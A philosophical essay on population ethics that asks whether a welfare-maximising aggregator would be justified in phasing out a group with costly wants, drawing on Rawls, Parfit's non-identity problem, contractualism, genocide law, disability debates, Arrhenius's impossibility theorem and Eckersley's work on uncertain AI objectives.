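Rawls would measure the forty's position by what he calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, rather than by counting satisfied wishes. His parties don't know what they will want, so they try to secure these goods, which are useful for almost any aim. This changes the result. If resources stand in for primary goods and everyone gets an equal share, each person has 22 units in KEEP, 22 in PHASE OUT and 10 in ENLARGE. Parties who use maximin reject ENLARGE and are indifferent between the other two.

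Indifference is better for the forty than a rule that prefers a world without them, but it doesn't protect them. An aggregator could still choose PHASE OUT for a trivial reason, such as administrative convenience. And if people like the forty are born, equal shares leave them with only four wishes each. The basic liberties would probably do more for them, by limiting what the aggregator can do to living parents in order to bring about PHASE OUT.

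It is also doubtful whether the parties in Rawls's original position can decide who will be born. They are contemporaries and know it, but they don't know which generation they belong to. Rawls rejects an assembly of everyone who will or could ever live because he thinks it would be too fantastic to guide anyone's intuitions. He expects the parties to consider questions between generations, including conservation and, at least in theory, "a reasonable genetic policy". Such a policy would affect who is born in later generations, but the parties who choose it already exist.

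Rawls saw a problem with this arrangement. Contemporaries can agree to save nothing for later generations without losing anything themselves, because no agreement now can change whether earlier generations saved. So he adds the assumption that the parties care about their descendants. In the worked example, that concern gives them no reason to reject PHASE OUT, since every descendant there gets all ten wishes.

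In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) thinks that Rawls created this difficulty unnecessarily. The veil could also hide from the parties that they are contemporaries, or they could assume that every generation, including earlier ones, will follow the principle they choose. But Hubin finds a paradox in the more obvious solution of letting all generations take part. Rawls's theory applies only where goods are scarce but not hopelessly so. Suppose the assembly therefore admits only generations in those conditions. Whether a later generation lives in them depends partly on how much earlier ones save, and that depends on the principle the assembly adopts. Who belongs in the assembly thus depends on what it decides, as in the boundary problem.

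Finneron-Burns (2017), in *The Intergenerational Original Position*, examines three possible memberships of Rawls's original position: contemporaries, actual people from different generations, and all possible people. She concludes that no plausible membership avoids the non-identity problem and produces acceptable principles while being consistent both internally and with the rest of Rawls's theory.

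### Imagining that one might never exist

Parfit rejects the certain-to-exist lottery because it isn't impartial. He argues that people choosing a principle that affects how many people exist mustn't assume that they will exist, just as people choosing a principle that would harm women mustn't assume that they are men.

Parfit illustrates the problem with assuming that the chooser will certainly exist by comparing two versions of the last generation in human history. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally badly, but for fifty years minus a day. A self-interested chooser who is certain to exist in whichever hell is chosen prefers Hell Two because it is a day shorter, even though it contains almost a million times as much suffering. Maximin also favors Hell Two, since its worst-off people are slightly better off than those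 in Hell One.

A chooser who might never exist avoids this mistake, because Hell Two greatly increases their chance of existing in agony. But Parfit rejects this version of the choice too. He says we can imagine a different history in which we were never born, but we can't suppose that we might never exist in the actual history of the world, so we can't ask what it would be rational to choose on that supposition. He concludes that the method doesn't work for questions about how many people there should be, much as Rawls thought it didn't work for the treatment of animals.

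Defenders of the wider lottery can reply that, in Hammond's model, non-existence is just another consequence. The chooser needs a preference about it, which people can have without supposing that they don't exist. For example, many people are glad to have been born. Rawls also stresses that the original position is a way of reasoning that living people can adopt at any time. They needn't believe its assumptions, just as a woman considering a law needn't believe that she might be a man. Vickrey's immigrant is easier to imagine but helps less, because an immigrant who fails to get in has a life somewhere else, and $c$ would measure how good that life is.

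These replies may make the lottery intelligible, but they don't supply a value for $c$. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds it incredible that people who don't exist have a level of welfare, and compares the idea to logic having a temperature, an example borrowed from the philosopher John Broome. A chooser can still give $c$ a number, but only by judging how good a life must be for its creation to improve the world, which is the question that choosing behind the veil was supposed to answer.

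### Respecting attitudes to risk

Harsanyi's chooser treats a 60% chance of a gain as worth 60% of the gain. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational people may be more cautious. In her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst result and adds each step up to a better result, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p^2$, a chooser who is certain to exist values KEEP at $8 + 0.6^2 \times 2 = 8.72$, between Harsanyi's 9.2 and Rawls's 8. PHASE OUT stays at 10 because it has no bad positions for a cautious chooser to worry about. Buchak combines this kind of caution with an equal chance of being anyone to defend a form of utilitarianism that gives more weight to the worse off. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her equal-chance assumption is untenable.

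Buchak also applies the theory to decisions made on other people's behalf. She argues that we should use their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Since we don't know how future people will feel about risk, she concludes that decisions mainly affecting them should be very cautious. Richard Pettigrew argues that people who want to maximise total welfare should, if they are cautious enough, support voluntary human extinction, because humanity's survival is a gamble that could go terribly wrong.

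Mogensen replies that to respect other people's attitudes to risk, we have to work out what a gamble is worth to each person first and then combine those values, rather than apply the attitudes to total welfare, as Pettigrew does. In an example from the 2022 working paper of the same title, two people each have welfare 5, and someone could instead toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are cautious, with $r(p) = p^2$, so each values the toss at $0.25 \times 11 = 2.75$ and would rather keep the 5. But the toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so applying their caution to the total favours the toss against the wishes of both.

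Pettigrew answers that we need to justify to people only the attitude to risk we adopt on their behalf, not the resulting choice. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive. It would be odd to tell the two people that we had respected their caution by doing what neither of them wanted.

The procedure that respects people's attitudes to risk fails when the population can vary. If someone exists under only some results of a gamble, the gamble as a whole has no defined value for them. Mogensen considers three repairs. One sets the value of non-existence at zero, which faces the objection about temperature. Another counts only people who are certain to exist. This is reasonable, but it makes attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the long-run future, because hardly anybody who might live then is certain to exist.

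The remaining repair takes each possible population and works out what the gamble is worth to each person in it, with a discount for risk. It adds up those values, then applies another discount for uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this on two gambles, each with three equally likely results. They are identical except that in one result the second gamble adds a person, Csaba, with a life worth living. Nobody else's welfare changes, yet the score falls from about 6.7 to 4.6. This happens because adding Csaba gives two of the results the same population, so the procedure treats them as a single gamble for each person in them and discounts it for risk that it had not counted before.

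Mogensen knows of no other principle that respects people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and still gives acceptable answers when it varies. An aggregator could therefore respect the caution of the hundred people alive today, but it would have no comparable way to respect the caution of people whose births depend on its decision.

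## Who can complain when a group is phased out

The sixty had no reason to prefer KEEP when choosing behind a veil of ignorance, but they would have one if PHASE OUT wronged somebody. The hundred people born under PHASE OUT can hardly object, since each gets all ten wishes. The others who might have a complaint are the people with hard-to-satisfy wants who are never born, and the forty people alive now, who would be the last of their kind.

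Whether the unborn can have a complaint depends on how the non-identity problem is resolved. Parfit developed the problem for policies that make the future worse, but it applies equally to policies meant to determine who will live in it.

### Why depletion seems to wrong nobody

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a community that can either deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries. For many centuries after that, life is much worse than it would have been under conservation, though still worth living. Most people who consider the case think the community has a reason to conserve. But the people who come later would never have existed if the community had conserved, which challenges the natural explanation that depletion harms them.

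As with Parfit's two energy policies, the choice gradually changes who has children together and when. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, their child would have come from a different egg and sperm and would have been somebody else. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

An aggregator that planned housing, transport and jobs would constantly affect who is born. The people alive when it makes a decision exist under every option, but thirty years later, few of the people under thirty would have existed whichever option it chose. Parfit thinks we can ignore such effects when nobody can predict them, and treat the population as fixed. That seems reasonable for a bus timetable, but it is harder to defend when the aggregator can predict what kind of people each option will produce, as in the worked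 example.

The philosopher David Boonin divides the argument into five premises, which Gardner quotes in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, a review of his book of that name. Boonin's case concerns a woman called Wilma, who can conceive a blind child now or take pills for two months and conceive a sighted one. She doesn't bother with the pills. Applied to depletion, the premises are:

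1. Depletion does not make later people worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms people only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Depletion harms nobody else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

It follows that depletion is not wrong. Similar reasoning applies to the next generation in the worked example, whichever option is chosen. Under KEEP, forty of its members get only eight wishes, but they would not exist under PHASE OUT, so KEEP doesn't make them worse off. Under PHASE OUT, those forty never exist, so they have no lives that could go worse. The third premise is the weak point when we apply the argument to PHASE OUT, because the forty people alive now exist under both options and may well suffer from the decision.

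### Accepting the conclusion

Boonin accepts the conclusion because he finds it more plausible than any way of rejecting a premise. He still thinks that an act can make things go much worse without wronging anyone. Parfit (2017) discusses Boonin's comparison with charity in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Most of us believe that giving a small sum that would save a distant child's life would be better, but that failing to give it isn't wrong. Boonin admits that some cases are harder to accept, such as an energy policy that kills tens of thousands of people centuries later so that people today can live slightly better.

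Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse if another possible act would be worse for nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. Taking the pills would have been almost no burden to Wilma, so by this test she acted wrongly.

Gardner points out that there can be a moral reason against an act that isn't wrong. Someone who breaks a lunch date to save a drowning child does nothing wrong, but the promise was still a reason to turn up. The non-identity argument, if it works, seems to show that Wilma has no reason to wait, which is even harder to believe. Risberg (2022) argues in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's solution also has problems with lives not worth living.

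Accepting the conclusion does little to help the forty, because an aggregator ranks outcomes, and Boonin agrees that one outcome can be worse than another even if no one is wronged. So KEEP could be permissible and still rank below PHASE OUT.

### The same-number principle

Parfit himself began by rejecting the fifth premise. He proposed that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. At least when the numbers are equal, this same-number principle, which he calls Q, explains what is wrong with depletion even if depletion harms no one.

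However, KEEP and PHASE OUT also contain the same number of people. Average welfare is 9.2 for those who live under KEEP and 10 for those who would have lived under PHASE OUT. The principle that implies depletion is wrong therefore also implies that KEEP is wrong and that the forty should be replaced.

Parfit gives a similar example. One medical programme would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat it. Another would test women before they conceive for a condition that has the same effect and can't be treated, but goes away within two months. Women who had it would wait to conceive. The first programme would cure 1,000 children a year. The second would lead to the birth of 1,000 children without the disability instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile because the same number of people would have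 the disability under either. He calls this the No-Difference View.

An aggregator that adopted this view would count replacing forty people at welfare 8 with forty others at 10 as just as good as raising the same forty from 8 to 10. Replacement would also use far fewer resources. Satisfying each person's last two wishes would take another 400 units in total if each of those wishes takes five units, whereas replacing the forty would save 1,200.

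As Parfit states it, the principle concerns only how well off people are, so using it against depletion but not against the forty would need a separate defence. One possible defence is that depletion spoils people's circumstances, while KEEP merely includes people who want different things. That distinction is hard to draw here, because the forty would get all ten wishes if they had 50 units each. Their shortfall is partly a shortage of resources, as it is for the people who live after depletion.

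A better answer is that the principle gives only one reason among others. Even by Parfit's test, choosing KEEP is wrong only if PHASE OUT is worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. People also seem less sure of the principle when the choice is private. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses whether your parents wronged anyone by having you together, if one of them could have had a happier child with a genetically superior partner. Most of us would probably say they wronged no one.

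Parfit later preferred a version of the principle that refers to benefits. He argues that causing someone to have a good life benefits that person. On this version, an outcome is in one way worse if the people in it benefit less than the people in another outcome would have. This makes the principle more personal, but the forty are still people whom the aggregator could have replaced with others who would benefit more.

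### Harm without being worse off

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) rejects the second premise. She argues that an action harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a lax policy on radioactive waste makes future people ill. They owe everything good in their lives to the policy, but a stricter policy would have given other people similar benefits without the illness. Harman holds that a harmful act is wrong when an alternative offers parallel benefits without parallel harms.

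She measures harm against a healthy bodily state, which she takes to be the norm for the species. By this standard, deafness is a harm, and a woman who conceives a deaf child acts wrongly if she could have had a hearing child by waiting two months. Gardner, in *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, instead argues that a condition harms people if they would be better off existing without it, even if nobody could have made them exist without it.

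Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, replies that Gardner's account counts far too much as harm. Everyone is mortal, and might be better off immortal, so all parents would harm their children by conceiving them. The account also implies that a woman who can only have blind children harms a child by conceiving it, though few people think she does wrong.

Neither account gives the forty people who are never born a complaint. On Harman's account, KEEP may cause no harm, since having costly wants isn't an illness. But if two unsatisfied wishes did amount to a harm, it would fall on the forty people born under KEEP, and PHASE OUT would offer parallel benefits without it. Gardner's account has the same implication, since the forty would be better off with all ten wishes satisfied. Both accounts concern complaints people can have about being created, and in this example those complaints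 support creating other people instead.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Melinda Roberts questions the first premise instead. Before the community chooses, any particular future person has only a tiny chance of being born under either policy. If the chances are about equal, each possible person has better prospects under conservation, because those born under it have better lives. This argument may restore the complaint against depletion, but it doesn't carry over easily to PHASE OUT. If genes determine people's wants, someone with costly wants has a small chance of being born under KEEP and none under PHASE OUT. But Roberts gives no moral weight to what people lose by never existing, so on her view this difference doesn't ground a complaint against PHASE OUT. If upbringing determines people's wants, the same child could grow up with costly or cheap wants, and would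 do better with cheap ones.

### Rights that existence cannot waive

One can reject the fourth premise by appealing to rights, since an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but it still violated his rights. Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave for $50,000. The child would not exist without the contract and has a life worth living, but the couple's conduct is outrageous.

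Parfit objects that people who are glad to be alive may waive such rights. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man born to a 14-year-old mother wrote an angry letter to *The Times*. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and didn't think his mother had wronged him. David Velleman answers that being glad to be born doesn't waive a birthright. Velleman seems to be right about the slave child, at least, since a slave can be glad to be alive without having agreed to be a slave.

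Rahul Kumar holds that Wilma owes it to "her child", whoever that turns out to be, to give the child's vital interests proper weight. Boonin replies that "her child" can mean two things. If it means the particular child Wilma has, she did as well by that child as she could. If it means a role that different children could fill, a role doesn't have rights.

Parfit also gives an argument against both the appeal to harm and the appeal to rights. Sarah knows that any child she conceives will die at forty, after a life that is probably well worth living. Clare could have such a child now, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Most of us think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare should wait. But if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. So if only Clare acts wrongly, it must be because she could have had the other child instead.

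A right not to be born into bad conditions could only make it harder to justify creating the forty. PHASE OUT would violate the rights of the unborn only if possible people had a right to be born. All possible people would then have to have that right, including those who would not be born under KEEP.

### What contractualists count as a complaint

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism bases right and wrong on what we can justify to each person. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that, for Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. They name him as a leading critic of giving weight to merely possible people. Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *Contractualism and Future Generations* that a contractualist has to settle who belongs to the "we" before working out what we could agree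 on, which is the boundary problem again.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) says that people have a complaint against an option if their welfare would be higher under another, and that the complaint is stronger the more the option affects their welfare. On some theories, we should choose the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest, rather than add up different people's complaints. Curran sets non-identity aside, but if we apply the definition to non-identity cases, nobody in the next generation has a complaint against either KEEP or PHASE OUT, because nobody in it would be better off under the other option.

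Theories based on complaints can explain why it is wrong to create a miserable person and why there is no duty to create a happy one, but not why, if you will create one of two people, you should create the one with the better life. In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, Aaron (2023) regards this as a defect and suggests that it is bad for people to fall short of what a human life could be, even if their own lives could not have gone better. On this view, someone who dies happy at thirty suffers a greater misfortune than someone who dies happy at seventy. If getting eight wishes instead of ten also falls short of human potential, Aaron's theory gives a reason against KEEP.

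Parfit would amend contractualism in a different way. In *Responses* (2017), he argues that we could reasonably reject some principles because following them would make things go much worse, judged impartially, even if no individual's burden would justify rejecting them. Contractualists could then condemn depletion, but they could also condemn KEEP because its population would be less well off.

So, unlike the same-number principle, a theory that counts only individual complaints can't explain the objection to depletion, but it also doesn't favor PHASE OUT for producing people who are better off. Any complaint that could decide between KEEP and PHASE OUT must come from somebody alive today.

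### The people who would be the last of their kind

What could the forty object to if nobody is going to kill them? (Killing people to replace them raises further problems about comparing populations.) Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks a similar question about the whole species. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because these affect people who exist.

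The most obvious complaint is about coercion. Unless the forty agree to PHASE OUT, the aggregator has to stop them from having children like themselves, by sterilising them, choosing their embryos or controlling how they bring up their children. They can object to this for the same reasons anyone else could, however valuable the lives it prevents would have been.

The group's existing members would also lose a community. As a group shrinks, its schools and clubs close, its language falls out of use, and its members find it harder to meet partners and friends who share their way of life. The philosopher Claudia Card called the loss of such relationships "social death", and thought it distinguished genocide from other mass killing. Many people also care about what happens after they die. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, bases much of our concern for the future on projects and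 traditions that we share with later generations. Someone who has spent forty years compiling a dictionary of a minority language has a stake in whether anyone will speak that language after they die.

These complaints could be enough to justify KEEP. The sixty alive today lose little if the next generation includes people unlike themselves, while each of the forty might lose a lot under PHASE OUT. If the aggregator compares the strongest complaint against each option and chooses the option where that complaint is weakest, it will probably choose KEEP. This gives the sixty a reason to vote for KEEP that doesn't depend on the unborn.

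But this protection depends on how living people feel. It disappears if the forty don't mind, or if the aggregator persuades them not to. It may also be weak if the aggregator acts slowly. If the group shrinks by 2% a year, no single year's loss is large, and under theories that don't add up complaints, there may be no complaint serious enough to stop the phase-out.

The non-identity problem also arises within the group. Someone born into it fifty years after the programme began probably owes their existence to it, much as later people owe theirs to depletion. That person can't say the original decision made them worse off, even if they grow up among empty schools. They can still object to continuing the programme, because they now exist whatever the aggregator decides next. So the aggregator would have to listen to the group's living members at every stage, not just at the start.

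### What the disability debate adds

Philosophers have debated phasing out groups mostly in connection with disability. In 2001 Julian Savulescu proposed a principle of procreative beneficence, by which parents who can choose between possible children should choose the one they expect to have the best life. This turns something like the same-number principle into advice for parents. Savulescu favored persuading parents rather than forcing them, and he defended the freedom of a deaf couple in the United States to use a deaf sperm donor in the hope of having a deaf child.

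Adrienne Asch and other disability scholars argued that selecting against a disability sends a hurtful message to people who live with it, because it treats one trait as more important than everything else about a possible child. Philosophers call this the expressivist objection. The man who wrote to *The Times* felt this kind of insult. Parfit answers that the man's mother could have given another child a better start, but this doesn't imply that the man's own existence is bad.

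Defenders of selection reply that parents can have many motives. A woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida doesn't insult people who have it, and a couple may doubt that they could cope. This reply works less well for an aggregator. The forty would be right to think that it would choose PHASE OUT because people like them lower the score.

Elizabeth Barnes disputes the assumption that disabled people are worse off. She argues that a physical disability is a "mere difference", comparable to being gay, which can bring disadvantages, many of them caused by how other people behave, but doesn't by itself make someone's life worse. Disabled people often rate their own lives higher than others expect, so an aggregator that relied on the majority's estimates could easily phase out a group that was doing well. If Barnes is right, the same-number principle gives no reason either to replace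 disabled people with non-disabled people or to keep disabled people in the population.

One could also dispute the forty's welfare score, since giving costly wishes a little more weight would make it as high as anyone's. But even when welfare is measured correctly, some groups will have less of it, and their members may still object to an aggregator that phases them out.

Robert Sparrow objects to procreative beneficence because of what it might require. Women live longer than men on average, so parents who want the child with the best prospects might all have to choose girls. In a racist society, they might have to choose children who would not suffer from racism. An aggregator would face the same problem on a larger scale. Prejudice lowers its victims' welfare, so removing the victims would raise average welfare, just as removing the prejudice would.

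People often say that a world without such groups would be poorer. Sparrow tests this by asking whether we should create people with worse prospects to restore kinds of human variation that the world had already lost. Far fewer people would agree to that, which suggests that some of diversity's appeal comes from attachment to existing groups. Valuing diversity also does little to protect the forty, because it benefits whoever enjoys living in a varied world, and six people with costly wants, or some other unusual group, might provide as much variety as forty.

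### Preventing births within a group

International law treats the prevention of births as a possible way of destroying a people. Under the United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948, five acts amount to genocide when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. They include killing and "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda gave sterilisation, forced birth control, separation of the sexes and prohibition of marriages as examples of such measures. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, concluded in 2021 that China had committed genocide, on the basis of birth prevention alone, which China denies.

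The clause protects a group that exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. Nobody has to identify the children who were never born or show that their lives would have been good. It would also be no defence to say that the next generation will be happier, or that other people's children will replace the missing ones.

The clause is an incomplete model for judging PHASE OUT. It covers only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups, which leaves out people with costly wants, as well as disabled people. Intent is also hard to apply to an aggregator that only maximises a score, and its designers might say that they never meant to destroy anyone. But PHASE OUT scores higher because the forty are missing, so their absence is the means to the gain, whereas a housing policy that happened to lower their birth rate might do so only as a side effect. The drafters also left out cultural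 genocide, so the Convention mostly wouldn't cover persuading the next generation to want different things.

### Groups that decline by choice

The clause covers only measures that somebody imposes, but groups sometimes decline because their own members choose not to continue them. The Shakers, a Christian sect in the United States, require celibacy and have dwindled from thousands of members to a handful. They may regret the decline, but nobody coerced or insulted them, so those who chose celibacy have no complaint against outsiders about the result.

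Parfit imagines a larger case, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Human history would then end with everyone's consent, but Parfit still thinks this would be very bad, and wrong, because the long lives would do much less good than humanity's survival would do for future people. His argument is weaker when one group ends and humanity continues. If equally happy people take the group's place, the only losses are to its living members, who have accepted them, and to diversity.

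Most real cases are less clear. Denmark has offered prenatal screening for Down syndrome to all pregnant women since 2004, and the great majority of those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. Each couple decides voluntarily, and no law requires anyone to reduce the number of people with the condition. But most of these couples do not have Down syndrome themselves, and people who do had little say in a policy that leaves them with fewer companions.

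Even the members rarely all agree. If thirty of the forty decide to have children whose wants take few resources to satisfy, the other ten lose much of their community. They can't reasonably demand that the thirty have children to keep them company, since that would also be coercion. They could reasonably ask the aggregator to keep their schools open or help them find one another.

An aggregator could also produce a decline that looks voluntary. It might offer housing only to parents who choose children with cheap wants, or make costly wants so hard to satisfy that few parents would choose them for a child. The forty would then consent to PHASE OUT one family at a time, on terms the aggregator had set. We could call the result voluntary only if we knew what they would have chosen on fair terms. That depends on what a fair share is for people whose wants cost five times as much, which is part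 of what the aggregator was supposed to work out.

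## Comparing populations of different size and make-up

Complaints from the forty people alive today may give an aggregator a reason to choose KEEP. But an aggregator that ranks outcomes also needs a population axiology, a rule for comparing populations, to score KEEP, PHASE OUT and ENLARGE. The main axiologies differ on whether a larger population is better, but much less on whether the forty should be replaced.

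### The main rules

*Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) reviews the candidate rules for comparing populations of different size and make-up. In what follows, $n$ is the number of people who ever exist under an option and $\bar u$ is their average lifetime welfare, where zero welfare means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

- The total rule scores an option by $n\bar u$.
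- The average rule scores it by $\bar u$.
- Variable-value rules score it by $\bar u\,g(n)$, where $g$ rises ever more slowly as $n$ grows and never passes a fixed ceiling. They behave like the total rule for small populations and like the average rule for large ones.
- Critical-level rules score it by $n(\bar u-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the critical level.
- Person-affecting views give less weight, or none, to people whose existence depends on the decision.

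One person-affecting view, necessitarianism, adds up the welfare of necessary people only. Another minimises harm. With $E(y)$ again standing for the people who exist under option $y$, the total harm is

$$H(y)=\sum_{i\in E(y)}\left[\max_z u_i(z)-u_i(y)\right]$$

where $z$ ranges over the options in which person $i$ exists. Each person's harm is how far they fall short of the best life they could have had, and the best option has the lowest total.

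In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley distinguishes narrow person-affecting views, which compare people only with themselves, from wide ones, which also pair up different people. A wide view can treat a child born under PHASE OUT as the counterpart of a child born under KEEP and count the KEEP child's lower welfare as a harm.

The table scores the next generation alone and assumes that nobody in it exists under more than one option. The variable-value row uses $g(n)=n/(n+100)$ as an illustration.

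| Rule | KEEP | PHASE OUT | ENLARGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 920 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Average | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Variable value | 4.6 | 5 | 6.9 |
| Critical level of 5 | 420 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Critical level of 10 | −80 | 0 | 0 |
| Critical level of 12 | −280 | −200 | −440 |
| Narrow person-affecting (either version) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide harm-minimising (lower is better) | 80 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the rules agree about the forty

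The rules differ most over ENLARGE, which comes first by a wide margin under the total rule and last at a critical level of 12. KEEP and PHASE OUT have the same number of people, so how a rule treats population size doesn't affect the comparison between them, and PHASE OUT scores 80 points more at every critical level. All the rules rank PHASE OUT above KEEP except the narrow person-affecting views, which rank the two equally.

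Each rule counts only the welfare of people who exist. If the forty are replaced, the only loss it counts is the welfare they would have had, and their replacements, who score 10, more than make up for that.

This would be hard to fix with a better formula. Greaves describes a condition called non-anti-egalitarianism, under which a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare. PHASE OUT has both advantages over KEEP, so any axiology that ranked KEEP higher would violate the condition, which Greaves thinks would be unacceptable.

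But philosophers usually compare populations on the assumption that other things are equal. Greaves, for example, allows that desert or shared culture might matter apart from welfare, and holds them fixed. A group's culture doesn't stay fixed when the group disappears, so an aggregator that maximises one of these formulas ignores the assumption that made the formula plausible.

### What is wrong with each rule

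Suppose PHASE OUT's hundred people already exist, and the aggregator can add either forty people at welfare 8 or one person at −5, whose life is mostly pain. Adding the forty lowers the average from 10 to 9.43, while adding the one person lowers it only to 9.85. So the average rule ranks adding the person in pain above adding the forty. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

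Critical-level rules have the same problem if the level is high. At a critical level of 10, adding the forty people scores −80, which is worse than the −75 for adding five people at −5. A low critical level avoids the worst cases but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, because a large enough population just above the level ranks higher than any other.

With the $g$ used in the table, the variable-value rule ranks the outcome as better when the forty are added to a population of a hundred. But if more than 400 people already live at welfare 10, adding even one person at 8 makes the outcome worse. In a population of 10,000 at welfare 10, the rule also ranks adding the one person in pain above adding the forty.

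So under some rules, the value of adding the forty depends on people the decision doesn't affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2024) calls such rules non-additive. It proves that as this background population grows, the average rule comes to agree with a critical-level rule whose level is the background population's average welfare. The sixty alone have a higher average than KEEP, but by the paper's formula, the average rule ranks KEEP higher once the background population has more than forty people at welfare 5. If the background average were 9, the forty would count against KEEP however large the background population was.

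The total rule avoids the sadistic conclusion but implies the repugnant one. In the example, it ranks 22,001 people at welfare 0.1 above ENLARGE. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, reply that we are bad at imagining large numbers and tend to forget that a life barely worth living is still good. They also point to Parfit's mere addition paradox. Adding a hundred people at 8 to a hundred at 10 seems to make things no worse. Moving all two hundred to 9.1 then seems better, since it raises total welfare and makes everyone equal. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population of lives barely worth living, without assuming the total rule.

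A more recent idea replaces the critical level with a range. Adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. One population is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. Chappell and colleagues think this faces less severe objections than the other rules. If the range runs from 0 to 9, the sixty alone are not better than KEEP, because KEEP is better at levels below 8. But PHASE OUT is better than KEEP at every level, so the rule still favors replacing the forty.

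Person-affecting views start from an attractive thought, which the philosopher Jan Narveson put as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. This is hard to turn into a ranking. If adding a person at welfare 5 and adding the same person at welfare 100 are each exactly as good as adding nobody, then it doesn't matter which life the person gets. Narrow views also run into the non-identity problem. Wide views avoid it by comparing different people, but that comparison counts against the forty.

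Some person-affecting views count bad lives against an outcome but don't count good ones in its favour. In their simplest form, these views imply that an empty world is better than one where almost everybody flourishes and a few people have a terrible disease.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

These problems are not just a matter of failing to find the right formula. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no population axiology can meet five conditions, each of which looks reasonable:

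- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- General non-extreme priority: giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can justify making one person slightly worse off, however badly off that person is.
- Non-elitism: making one of the best-off people slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
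- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives, at some level of badness, that it is never better to add than any number of good lives.
- Weak quality addition: whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The total rule violates weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of suffering. The average rule, variable-value rules, and rules with a critical level above a barely good life all violate weak non-sadism.

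Arrhenius assumes that only finitely many levels of welfare separate any two lives, or that we can treat them that way. Someone could resist the theorem by rejecting this assumption and denying that a series of small steps ever leads from a barely good life to an excellent one. The philosopher Simon Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems allow gains for people who already have good lives to make up for somebody else's suffering, which he considers immoral.

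Neither objection helps the forty much. Suppose PHASE OUT's unspent 1,200 units made every life there slightly better than 10. Everyone in PHASE OUT would then be better off than everyone in KEEP, and egalitarian dominance would require the aggregator to prefer PHASE OUT. Unless the two differ in something besides welfare, a designer who wants KEEP to win must reject egalitarian dominance, which is probably the hardest of the five conditions to deny.

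### Giving an AI an uncertain objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concludes from an earlier theorem of Arrhenius's and similar results that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single objective that ranks every outcome. An objective learned from people has the same problem, because if it ranks every outcome, it must still break one of the theorem's conditions.

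The proofs that Eckersley considers describe a series of possible worlds. One condition requires the second world to be at least as good as the first, another requires the third to be at least as good as the second, and so on. The final condition contradicts the rest by ranking the first world above the last. An AI could refuse to rank some of these pairs. Eckersley shows that it must leave at least two comparisons open, because if it left only one open, the others would together settle it.

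Alternatively, the AI could assign a probability to each possible ranking. If a cycle has $n$ steps, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. The probabilities of breaking each step therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities is $1/n$ or more. With four steps, at least one condition has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. Eckersley suggests that the AI might act only when one option is sufficiently likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision.

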